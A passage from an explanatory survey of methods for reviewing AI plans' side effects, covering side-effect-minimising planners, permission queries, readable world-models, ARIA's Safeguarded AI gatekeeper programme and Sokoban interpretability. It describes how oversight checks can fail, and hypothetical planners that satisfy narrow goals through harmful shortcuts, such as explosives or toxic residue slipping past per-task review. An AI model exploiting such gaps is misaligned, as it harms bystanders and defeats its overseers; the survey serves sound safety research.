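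Some side effects occur in every plan that works. Klassen and McIlraith call these necessary side effects, and call the rest discretionary. The truck cannot reach the factory without leaving cell 0, but it could avoid leaving oil behind if it were able to clean up after itself. Existing planning methods can find landmarks, which are conditions that hold at some point in every successful plan. The same methods can find changes that every successful plan must cause at least temporarily. A reviewer could then see when a veto is pointless because every replacement plan would have the same effect.

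### Counting what others lose

The simplest way to use the definition is to look for the plan with the fewest side effects, but this counts a broken vase the same as a moved chair. Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is bad often depends on who else it affects, so they also propose two objectives that count what a plan takes away from other agents.

In the full version of the truck example, a beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Neither can enter an oily cell. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three goals. A plan has a goal side effect when some agent could have reached a goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards. Given a set H of goals g paired with agents i, and a weight w for each pair, the score of a plan is

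Σ w(g, i) × [1 if i can no longer reach g, otherwise 0]

The best plan has the lowest score. With every weight set to 1, the straight drive scores 3. The truck can clean up to three cells, and one plan that does so scores 1, because the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. The weights can stand for the probability that an agent will want the goal next, or for how important it is to keep that option open.

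Under that plan the raccoon has to take a different path than usual. The third objective counts this as a loss too. It pairs each goal with a policy, a rule that gives an agent's next action in each state, and counts the goals whose policies no longer reach them. The plan scores 2.

These lists are easier to judge than a list of fluents. A council learns more from "The eastern farms can no longer irrigate" than from a groundwater reading. But somebody has to supply H, and a farm missing from H can lose its water without affecting the score. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals in its set might disrupt others even more than it would have otherwise.

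The second objective does not count two other kinds of loss, even when H is complete. It checks only whether a goal is still reachable, so it records no loss for a farmer who can still irrigate but must drill a well three times as deep. It also tests each goal separately, so two farms both pass if the remaining groundwater can supply either one but not both.

### Turning side effects into costs

Existing planners can find the plan with the lowest total penalty when each action has a numerical penalty. Klassen and colleagues therefore compile each objective, meaning they rewrite the problem so that the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one with the fewest side effects of the chosen kind.

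For changed fluents, the compiled problem has an extra action called `end`, which becomes available once the plan has reached the goal and rules out further ordinary actions. The planner must then check off every fluent outside the goal, using a "tick" action with zero cost if the fluent has the same value as at the start, or a "cross" action with a cost of 1 if it has changed. In the four-cell example, which has a position fluent and an oil fluent for each cell, the planner checks off seven fluents with three ticks and four crosses, so the plan has a cost of 4. A reviewer can also read the crosses as a list of side effects, although the paper does not use them for this.

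The compilation for policies works backward from each goal. It calculates what must be true for the last step of the raccoon's route to succeed, then for the last two steps, and so on. If any of these conditions holds when the truck has finished, the planner can tick off the raccoon's route without a penalty. Otherwise, it incurs a penalty equal to the route's weight.

Preserving goals takes more work, because the planner must solve an extra planning problem for every goal in H to check whether it can still be reached. When the truck arrives, a `clone` action saves a copy of the state. The planner then acts as the beaver and tries to reach the tree. If it succeeds, it marks the goal as achieved, and if it fails, it takes a penalty equal to the goal's weight. It then restores the saved state before trying the next goal.

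Klassen and colleagues tested all three compilations on 12 problems. One was the truck problem, and the others came from adapted versions of standard benchmarks about air travel, floor painting and storage. Two of the 12 repeat a storage problem with irrelevant objects added. The totals for the other ten are:

| What the planner minimises | Changed fluents | Policies blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
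|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the goal | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed fluents removed about a third of the changes but helped the other agents much less. In the truck problem it cut the changes from 17 to 13, and the animals still could not reach any of their three goals. In one floor-painting problem it cut them from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. These are ten very small problems, and the authors find it difficult to draw conclusions from the numbers, but the floor-painting case is enough to show that a plan with fewer changes can do more harm. A reviewer who picks the plan with the shortest list of changes may therefore pick a more harmful one.

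Ordinary planning took at most half a second per problem. Planning to minimize side effects took between about 5 seconds and nearly 3 minutes, plus compilation time. In one storage problem, tripling the number of objects raised the time needed to find a plan with the fewest changed fluents from 7 seconds to 163.5, though none of the new objects mattered. The authors think better compilation could help. Searching for plans with fewer side effects is the slow part. Listing the side effects of an existing plan takes only one prediction and one pass through the fluents, so a reviewer could have the list even where the search is too slow.

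### Asking which changes are allowed

A model of a real town could list thousands of changes, so somebody has to shorten the list. One approach is to ask the user in advance which things may change, and to choose the questions carefully. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes a robot that divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it has not asked about, which it never changes without permission.

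Their robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The others go through a door that the robot would have to open, and two of them also involve moving a box. To decide which features to ask about, the robot first plans as though it could change anything, and finds that it would dirty the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, which adds the door and a box to the list. It keeps forbidding combinations of the listed features and replanning until it finds no new ones. In this example, four features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them. The robot never asks about the third box or the third door, because no best route would disturb them.

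If the user will answer only one question, covering at most k features, the robot chooses it by regret. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best permitted plan after the robot asks question q, when c is the set of features the user would in fact allow it to change. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The maximum regret of a question q is the most the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′, and the robot asks the question for which this is smallest. Suppose the carpet route takes 4 minutes, the door route takes 7, and a route already known to be safe takes 12, and the robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 12 minutes when it could have taken 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case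 is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then takes 12 minutes when it could have taken 4, a regret of 8. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet, since that question has the smaller maximum regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation on a grid of 36 cells with ten carpets, in 1,500 random layouts. Their algorithm matched exhaustive search in the quality of its questions and was much faster as k grew. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when it could ask about four of ten relevant features. The experiment involved no people, so it tested the choice of questions but not how well people answer them.

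Unlike a veto, the user's answer applies to every later plan. But the user answers without seeing a plan, and the basic method allows only "yes" or "no" for each feature, even though the town might accept a drop of half a metre and refuse one of two metres. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it again, and note that these increase the number of possible questions.

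The regret criterion measures how much time or reward the planner could lose, not how bad a change would be. The only protection against bad changes is the rule against changing anything without permission. In a detailed model, almost every useful plan changes something nobody has mentioned, so the robot may start with no permitted plan. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, addresses this case by choosing questions that minimize the expected number needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

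### Filtering out what follows from the goal

Sorting the side effects by cause could also shorten the list. Taylor et al. suggest that follow-on effects, which result from achieving the goal, are probably intended and that other effects are probably not. They propose using causal counterfactuals to distinguish the two, but don't specify the method further. Causal counterfactuals predict what would happen if somebody set one variable directly and left its causes alone.

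For the town, the program could set the drinking-water supply directly to its new level, without wells or pipes, and check what else changes. More houses appear and take over fields, so those changes come off the list of side effects. The groundwater stays on the list because nobody pumps anything in this run. The program should subtract only the part of the harvest loss that comes from the houses.

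The filter does not work on a plain STRIPS model, where fluents change only through actions and do not directly affect each other. If the program sets "truck at 3" to true without an action, no other fluent changes, so the model has the truck in two places at once. The program needs a causal model like the town's graph, or at least a model of how people will act once the goal is achieved.

Exempting everything downstream of the goal is risky, as the example of cars painted with self-replicating machines shows. *Low impact* considers exempting only the effects that would follow from most ways of achieving the goal, which resembles the distinction between necessary and discretionary side effects. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, so that effect would be exempt, but very few lead to machines that spread. *Low impact* also gives a counterexample to this narrower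 exemption. People who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant want it to keep radioactivity from escaping, and would not accept whatever amount a typical shutdown releases. The town has a similar problem, because nearly every way of supplying more water leads to houses on the fields. The narrower exemption would therefore still remove the loss of farmland from the report, though the council may need to discuss that effect most.

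It would therefore be better to use the causal test to sort the list and keep the follow-on effects visible under their own heading. Taylor et al. also want the system to ask its operator about possible effects of both kinds.

### Effects that no list can show

Permissions and causal filters both assume that the harmful effect is on the list to begin with. In their paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues give six reasons why people might leave something important out of a goal. A list of changed fluents helps with some of them. The truck examples in this table are new:

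| Why the goal is incomplete | Example | Does the list help? |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not think of an effect | Nobody remembers that the truck leaks | Yes, the oil is listed |
| The person misunderstands what a fluent refers to | "Oil" means a deep pool, and the reader pictures a few drops | Partly: the entry is there, but the reader may dismiss it |
| The person does not know which fluents exist | The operator cares about oil but doesn't know that a goal can mention it | Yes, the list shows the fluent's name |
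| The model has no fluent for the effect | Oil seeps into a stream that the model leaves out | No |
| The model wrongly rules the effect out | The description of driving omits the leak | No |
| The person expects common sense | The operator assumes that the truck will keep animals' paths clear | Yes, if the reader works out that oil blocks the animals |

When the model has no fluent for the stream, the list still has its four entries and looks just as complete. The same problem occurs in software. A programmer who lets a language-model agent edit a project can use the version-control system to list every changed line. That list is complete for the files the system tracks, but if the agent also sent an email or deleted a record from an outside database, the list won't include either action. An official forecast of a project's environmental effects can also omit an effect without any sign that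 it is missing.

Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to learn more of each action's effects than a particular goal requires. This is the right remedy when a model lacks the terms to describe a side effect, but it makes the list of side effects longer. A model with a fluent for every stream, nest and drain would report many harmless changes along with the harmful one, and the reviewer would rely more on filters, which can remove the harmful change too. Having the robot ask permission doesn't solve the problem of missing terms, because it can ask only about features in its model.

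Wrong dynamics can mislead a reviewer even more. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it because its model does not include that effect. If the model had a fluent for the rug being clean but still lacked the effect, the compiled plan would mark the fluent as unchanged, and even a reviewer who thought to check the rug would wrongly conclude that it stays clean.

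Klassen and colleagues suggest catching errors of this kind while the plan is running, by monitoring for side effects as well as for progress towards the goal. If a sensor finds oil on cell 1 after the model predicted none, the operator can stop the truck before it reaches cell 2. Monitoring helps only when the damage appears early enough for stopping to make a difference, so it would do little about salt water that reaches the wells in year thirty. It also doesn't help with missing vocabulary, because a monitor that records only the model's fluents will not record the stream. Somebody has to supply that knowledge from outside the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes two approaches. In one, the agent gets such knowledge from users' feedback. The other changes the agent's surroundings so that the effect is less of a problem.

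## Searching a world-model that people can read

Klassen and colleagues tested their planners in small, hand-written worlds. A planner for a real town would need a far larger model that people could still read. Researchers have proposed three ways to get such a model: extracting it from a trained neural network, having a computer write it in symbols from data, or having experts build it and check plans against it by mathematical proof. In each case a separate planner would search the finished model, so a reviewer could examine the same predictions the planner used.

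### Extracting the model from a network

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis imagines that people can read and edit everything an advanced AI knows about the world, while its plans and values remain opaque. He argues that this would be enough to make AI safe. People could discard everything except the world-model, then train a new policy on it or write a search algorithm for it by hand. The new planner would not inherit any goals the original AI had formed. The world-model would stop learning once it was removed. Ruthenis thinks engineers could add a way to improve it, but people would then have to keep rereading it.

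Ruthenis expects the world-model to be a separate part of the network, with its contents in a consistent format. He argues that when two complex systems work together, they develop a channel with a stable message format. An AI's planner and its many habitual reactions all have to look up concepts in the world-model, so the concepts need a common format. Anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. Ruthenis also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds studying the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. If this is right, many of the AI's concepts would make sense to people.

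His argument for a single model rather than many small ones uses the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never affected each other, the AI could keep a separate model for each. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, it would benefit from knowing that a heated argument distracts the player. A planner that can use both kinds of knowledge might start an argument to win the game.

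Ruthenis himself cites evidence against this view. The ROME technique edits individual facts inside a language model. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model writes about the tower as though it stood there, but doesn't mention the tower when it writes about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also don't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place shouldn't behave this way.

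Ruthenis considers three explanations for why nobody has found a unified world-model in today's networks. They may have one that is still undiscovered, they may not be capable enough to need one, or training may not push them towards one. He favours a mixture of the first two. The second would be awkward for his proposal, because researchers could then practise extraction only on very advanced systems. He warns that an AI with an accurate model of itself may already be clever enough to make reading its mind dangerous.

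Extraction has a further problem when the aim is to find side effects. Ruthenis cites a theorem about what an AI must remember to choose well, and concludes that an AI keeps the information that matters for its decisions and drops the rest. An AI trained to drive would learn about heavy clouds, because rain affects driving, but not about planes overhead. Many side effects also involve facts that don't matter for the AI's task. A network trained to keep a town supplied with water need not learn that springs feed the river unless the river affects the supply, so the model people extract from it could be readable but omit the springs. Training on a wider range of tasks would help, because more facts would affect the network's decisions.

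Ruthenis also distinguishes a store of concepts from an engine that simulates what would happen. His reasons for expecting a readable format apply mainly to the store. He is less sure that people could follow the simulations, because the AI's habits would influence them in opaque ways. But a reviewer needs the simulations most, since a consequence report comes from running one. He also expects world-models to be "lazy", storing a compressed summary and working out details only on request. If so, a review program would have to request the state of the river before it could list any change there.

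Critics of extraction also question whether people could use the result. Suppose the model has 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion links, each recording how strongly one numbered node implies another. A plan would be a list of a few thousand numbers, and a reader could not tell from it whether anyone would die. An AI that kept learning and edited its model five times a second would make 18,000 edits an hour. One reply is that people could simulate a plan in the model and reject it if it led to mass deaths. They would need to identify only the nodes that stand for people and deaths, but the test would miss every harm whose nodes nobody had identified.

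### Writing the model in symbols from data

Ruthenis later proposed an approach that avoids decoding a network. *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a compression process that would produce a symbolic world-model with no agent attached. For example, a list of the even numbers from 2 to 2,000 has a thousand entries, but one line of Python can generate them all, and that line also makes the pattern explicit. Ruthenis expects the shortest exact description of a large and varied body of data to state each pattern once and define complicated things in terms of simpler ones. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

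Python may be a clumsy language for describing the world, so the shortest description might define a better language and use that for the rest. Ruthenis argues that people could still follow it. The definitions add to the total length, so the process would favour ones that build up from Python in simple steps. It would also avoid putting part of the model in a neural network, because listing every parameter would make the description longer. This argument assumes that the world has a simple layered structure. If some part of the world, such as how people recognise a face, has no short description, a large network might be the shortest option.

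Earlier attempts to have computers learn in symbols mostly failed. Ruthenis blames the method of searching from one symbolic structure to the next, and says that only the output of his process has to be symbolic. He divides the work into three subproblems:

| Subproblem | What it involves | Status according to Ruthenis in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Finding the high-level thing that many low-level variables make up, such as the cell that a set of molecules forms | Theory well developed; looks highly tractable |
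| "Truesight" | Recognising a known thing when different variables make it up, such as a pattern that moves across a grid | Understood in concept, but not yet formalised |
| Dataset-assembly | Dividing raw data into sets of examples that share a structure | Some preliminary ideas |

The first two depend on each other, because the process needs many examples of an abstraction to learn it but must already know the abstraction to recognise them. Dataset-assembly is supposed to resolve this circularity, but it is the least developed of the three. This makes it hard to rely on Ruthenis's estimate that the whole problem might take three to five years, although he also allows for most of a decade.

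He also acknowledges that the shortest program is often hard to read, because programmers who want to save characters use obscure tricks. He hopes that practical adjustments will limit this. Another risk he acknowledges is that a process powerful enough to compress the world might itself be dangerous. He says he might scale back the agenda if making the model safe is harder than he expects.

### Building the model with experts and proofs

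The third way to make the model readable is to have people approve it as it grows. David Dalrymple, a programmer who writes as davidad, described this in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted to separate learning about the world from planning and acting. He pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and uses it to plan, though nobody trained that model to be readable.

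In Dalrymple's design, AI services propose parts of a formal model based on scientific data, and people review them much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system records who has approved each part and where reviewers disagree. Other AI services help people express what they want in the model's terms. A planner then looks for policies that do well, and a bargaining program selects a compromise between the people affected. Finally, those people read reports and decide, perhaps by a weighted majority vote, whether to go ahead.

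People therefore approve the model, the formal statement of what they want, and the policy. The final reports also predict what will happen if nobody adopts the policy, which would let a town separate the effect of new wells from that of a drought.

Some of the AI services look for mistakes before there is a plan to review. They generate sequences of events that the model allows but people would find surprising. If a simulated summer showed the groundwater falling while the river stayed full, an engineer who had seen the springs could correct the model. Other services generate sequences that satisfy people's wishes as formally specified but that people would probably hate. Searching early has an advantage over reviewing only finished plans, because a person's local knowledge can improve every later prediction.

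Proof enters when a program checks a policy against the model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches. Each combines a world-model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which provides a proof or a bound on the risk. Since people may not know which model is right, the verifier can use a whole set of them. A simple version of the test is

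max over M in 𝓜 of P_M(violation | π) ≤ ε

Here 𝓜 is the set of models, π is the plan, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of violating the specification. The plan has to pass even under the model that gives it the worst result. Suppose the farms lose their water once the groundwater has fallen by 1.5 metres, and each new well lowers it by 20 centimetres in one model and 30 centimetres in another. Six wells would lower it by 1.2 or 1.8 metres, so the verifier rejects them. Four wells would lower it by 0.8 or 1.2 metres, so they pass. Engineers who are unsure about the springs could include one model in which groundwater affects the river and another in which it doesn't. But if they include too many pessimistic models, no useful plan will pass.

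Dalrymple and colleagues require the world-model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". This requirement can miss side effects. If the specification limits the fall in groundwater but doesn't mention the river, a model without the river can meet the requirement. A plan could then be correctly proved to meet the specification and still dry up the river. A broader specification, such as a ban on actions that might plausibly harm a person, would make more effects relevant. But it would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues accept are difficult to write.

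Dalrymple recognises that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He is encouraged by Google's code, because he says at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. The comparison is too favourable, because programmers also run their code and fix what breaks, whereas a town can't test a thirty-year forecast that way before acting on it. Dalrymple also warns that an AI's explanation of the model cannot replace understanding it, because such explanations are often untrue.

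Some critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model. A commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* found it very implausible that this would be as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider, and doubted that the method could produce even a provably safe robot factory. Dalrymple expected that if one of his assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the model never predicts well or nobody completes the proofs, but it is less reassuring if the model predicts well in every test and leaves out something nobody thought to test.

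### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple later developed the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). His programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), launched a programme that now has £59 million in funding. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its proposals against such guarantees.

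The programme has since changed course. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the latest general AI models had exceeded his expectations and that he thought they would soon provide many of the necessary abilities anyway. He said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

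It also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but the first-round projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced that Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and that Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, was taking over as director. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple told the *Guardian* in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time.

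In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would aim to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and would finish at the end of 2027. After a funding call closed in July, ARIA chose eight projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

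In this version, machines check the proofs, while people review the specifications and assumptions on which the proofs depend. Ammann wants tools that show these reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the model while a system is running.

Cybersecurity is a more promising field for this than town planning, because engineers can define exactly what software may do to a computer's memory. There is also a precedent in seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had proved correct. It withstood attacks by expert testers in real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But its success is weak evidence that the approach would work for towns, because nobody can write down everything in a town that a well might affect.

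### Cutting a region out of the causal graph

Even with a readable model, people still need a way to state the goal. One proposal uses the causal graph itself and assumes that the model already divides the world into understandable variables, each with a location. Its example is an AI that has to build a fusion power plant. It works as follows:

1. Draw a boundary around a region that includes the equipment the AI controls. The boundary should be a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes.
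2. Describe the goal as a small program that could take the region's place. For a fusion plant, the program takes in water and puts out helium and electricity.
3. In a copy of the model, delete everything inside the boundary and insert the program.
4. In the original model, search for actions that make the boundary behave as it does in the copy.

If B stands for the variables on the boundary, the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

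D(P(B | do(a)), P*(B))

P(B | do(a)) is the predicted behaviour of the boundary if the AI takes those actions, P*(B) is its behaviour in the altered copy, and D measures the difference between them. The goal doesn't specify what the plant should look like, so the planner is free to find a good design. The planner also doesn't have to simulate the whole world, because it only has to match the boundary.

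Critics objected that the planner may satisfy the program in unwanted ways. For example, a battery and a leaking balloon also put out electricity and helium. The user could rule these out by requiring years of output, but a working reactor might still leak radiation. If the region is a warehouse, the planner doesn't predict what happens to people outside it, so their deaths would not affect the score. The user could add a limit on radiation, but would then also have to think of toxic chemicals, waste heat, and magnetic fields that disrupt nearby electronics.

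The user could instead require everything else that crosses the boundary to stay as it was. This would cover harms that nobody had listed, as long as the boundary's variables could express them. But every real power plant gives off some heat, so no plan would match exactly. Someone would have to decide how much each kind of mismatch matters, since a small leak of poison may matter more than a lot of warm air. Alternatively, a reviewer could trace the finished plan's effects through a larger model. This would keep the search small, but it would need a good model of the surroundings, which the proposal was designed to do without.

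A second objection applies even if the simulation is perfect. Suppose the quickest way to maintain the reactor involves breaking open its vacuum chamber, and the rush of air fires a small metal nut through the window at the speed of a bullet. The simulation predicts the nut's path correctly, but the AI's score depends only on whether the reactor works and whether radiation escapes, so the planner has no reason to avoid this outcome. A human who reads "open vacuum valve 6" in the list of actions is unlikely to foresee the flying nut.

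The world-model represents the harm, but the report leaves it out because it lists actions without their effects. A list of changed fluents would include the broken window and the nut's new position, though perhaps among thousands of harmless entries. If the model ended at the warehouse wall, the list would show that the window had broken and a nut had left the room, but not whether the nut had hit anyone.

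### Splitting the work into small tasks

A defender of this kind of system suggested giving it smaller jobs, such as building the auxiliary power supply from a given set of parts. People and other AI models would check each piece of work. To keep the human checkers alert, another AI would occasionally insert obviously sabotaged work, as airport security systems add images of weapons to the scans that screeners inspect. The defender thought this could cut the labour needed by a factor of a thousand.

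Small tasks do make the nut easier to catch, because a reviewer who checks only the opening of one valve has time to ask where the air will go. The planted errors would also measure how often reviewers notice a problem, but only for the kinds of sabotage that somebody had thought to plant.

Critics replied that small tasks have side effects too. An AI that has to move a box across a laboratory could detonate a nearby explosive, because the blast would move most of the box to the right place. One that has to loosen a stuck bolt could push a crowbar against the vacuum chamber and bend the chamber until it leaks. It might instead dissolve the bolt with a chemical whose residue reacts with something in a later task and produces toxic gas. In this last case, each task could pass its own review, as with wells approved one at a time.

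The defender answered that the robots would learn mainly by imitating people, so they would rarely try anything as strange as using explosives to move a box. A simulation would also predict what the robot should see next, and when its errors built up, the robot would call a human supervisor. This would probably prevent many crude accidents, but it would help less with the nut, because a correct simulation produces no errors to trigger the call. A robot that only imitates people is also unlikely to find plans much better than theirs, which removes much of the reason for using a powerful planner.

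The estimated thousandfold saving would leave little time for review. If a project normally takes 100,000 hours of human work, people would have 100 hours for everything they still do, and choosing between fusion designs could take all 100. If choosing designs and reviewing the work took 5,000 hours, the saving would be twentyfold at most. That would still be valuable, so the reply doesn't depend on the larger figure. But it works only if the plan can be divided into parts that people can judge separately, and the toxic gas example shows that this isn't always possible.

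### Reading plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have read and altered plans inside small neural networks. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into the wrong corner stays there. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play without giving it a planner or a model of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

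Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans inside such a network. The network played levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The answer to each question was one of the four directions or "never". They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read the answers from the network's internal activity. The two answers for each of the 64 squares form a 128-answer map of the network's plan for moving the player and the boxes.

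A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and could steer the player along it. They also saw the network develop plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like a search algorithm that works from both ends.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar results in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). Their network had 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. It sometimes moved in circles before attempting a difficult position, which gave it more time to compute. Their probes predicted its future moves and could change them. They then modified the network, which was originally limited to 10 by 10 grids, to play on larger ones.

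In a 2025 paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Certain channels in the network represent movement in particular directions. Small sets of weights extend a path from one square to the next, so they act as a simple model of what each move does. But the network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan, so the network has no unified picture of the warehouse.

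These results give Ruthenis's proposal mixed support. Researchers found readable concepts in the network and changed its behavior by changing them. But they did not find a separate world-model that they could remove and give to another planner, because the knowledge of how moves work is part of the machinery that builds the plans. Ruthenis could reply that such a small network doesn't need a separate module. That would be consistent with his view of language models, but it means the Sokoban results can't confirm his central prediction.

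Seeing a plan before the player moves would be very useful to a reviewer, but the probes detect only what researchers chose in advance to look for. Suppose some floor tiles cracked when a box crossed them, without affecting the score. The map would show the box's route but not the cracks. A reviewer who knew about the tiles could work out the damage from the route, but the network might not represent the damage at all.

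### World-models written as programs

Other researchers have had computers learn readable models from the start. Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model to write many short programs, each of which describes one regularity in a video game. One program might say that a ball reverses direction when it hits a paddle. The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

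P(next state | history) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to the next state, and θᵢ is a weight that the system learns from observations. Suppose a program with a weight of 1 gives a ball an 80 percent chance of going up and a 20 percent chance of going down, and a program with a weight of 2 gives 40 and 60 percent. The products are 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 for up and 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 for down. Dividing each by their sum, 0.2, gives a 64 percent chance of up and a 36 percent chance of down. A program with a weight of zero has no effect on the result.

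Piriyakulkij and colleagues learned models of the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge* from only a few observations. They gave the models to a separate planner, which played well and could handle levels it had not seen. This is a small-scale version of the arrangement that the three routes aim for. A person can read each program in a model, but a prediction depends on all the programs that apply and on their weights, so a reviewer would still need a tool to show which programs produced a particular effect.

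In *One Life to Learn*, Zaid Khan and colleagues (2025) made the learning conditions harder by having their system, OneLife, learn a survival game with random events from a single unguided attempt. OneLife writes the game's rules as laws, each with a precondition and an effect, as in STRIPS, but the effects can be uncertain. For any observation, it adjusts only the laws whose preconditions hold, which makes it easier to learn about rare events.

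The tests measured whether OneLife could tell plausible next states from implausible ones and generate states close to the real ones. It outperformed a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. Its simulations of several strategies also identified the better ones. For a side-effect review, the other seven scenarios matter too, because a harmful effect could depend on a rule that the system had learned badly.

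Both systems were given descriptions of the game in terms of objects, so they did not have to discover the objects themselves. Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game *Crafter* so that it provided its complete state in this form. Nobody can supply such a description of a town. Games also let researchers compare every prediction with what happens next. The town must decide on the wells before it can check its forecast for year thirty, and its residents will change their behaviour in response to whatever it builds.

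None of these systems comes close to modelling a town, and ARIA doesn't promise that its programme will produce such a model. Ammann would like to model epidemiology, ecology and the economy formally, among other subjects. She suggests that because causes in these fields are uncertain, checks may have to test whether a model is consistent rather than correct. Such a check could pass a model of the town that left out the springs.

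## Judging a plan by its predicted video

Some neural world-models predict what a camera would record after a given series of actions. The consequence report is then a short video that anyone can watch, so nobody has to decode the network or describe a town in symbols. However, the reviewer learns only what the camera would record.

### Learning from imagined behaviour

A program that learns by trial and error usually has to do something dangerous before it learns to avoid it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed letting the danger happen only inside a learned world-model. Their method, ReQueST, asks a user to judge imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It works as follows:

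1. The program takes random actions in a training environment and learns a world-model from what happens.
2. It uses the world-model to compose new trajectories, including ones it has never experienced, and shows them to the user.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program trains a reward model, a group of neural networks that predict the user's labels. It then returns to step 2, until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
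5. A planner searches the world-model for the actions with the highest predicted score and carries them out.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the world-model, J(τ) is how useful the user's labels for it would be, and λ sets the weight given to realism. If λ is too low, the user may see footage that makes no sense. If it is too high, the program shows only familiar situations.

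Nobody can calculate exactly how useful a label will be, so ReQueST uses four substitutes for J and composes one trajectory with each. It looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree, those unlike any the user has already labelled, and those with the lowest and the highest predicted scores. The low-scoring ones give the user examples of danger to confirm. The high-scoring ones are the most useful for review, because they show what the planner would choose if it acted now. If the reward model has wrongly learned to favour some behaviour, the user can see this and correct it before the planner acts.

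The reward model turns its predicted labels into a score by multiplying the probability of each label by a fixed value for that label and adding the results. Suppose the values are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 60 percent chance of being good, 30 percent of being neutral and 10 percent of being unsafe scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The planner would choose a step certain to be neutral over this one, because the neutral step scores 0, even though this one is probably good.

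In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the final test. Methods that collected feedback only on places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75 percent of tests. ReQueST could simulate the agent in the trap and collect feedback on that. Its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

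These results show what the method can do with an ideal reviewer, because a program that knew the correct scores supplied all the labels. Human reviewers may get bored or misread a picture. The random actions in step 1 can also be dangerous outside a simulation, though Reddy and colleagues suggest learning the world-model from safe expert demonstrations instead.

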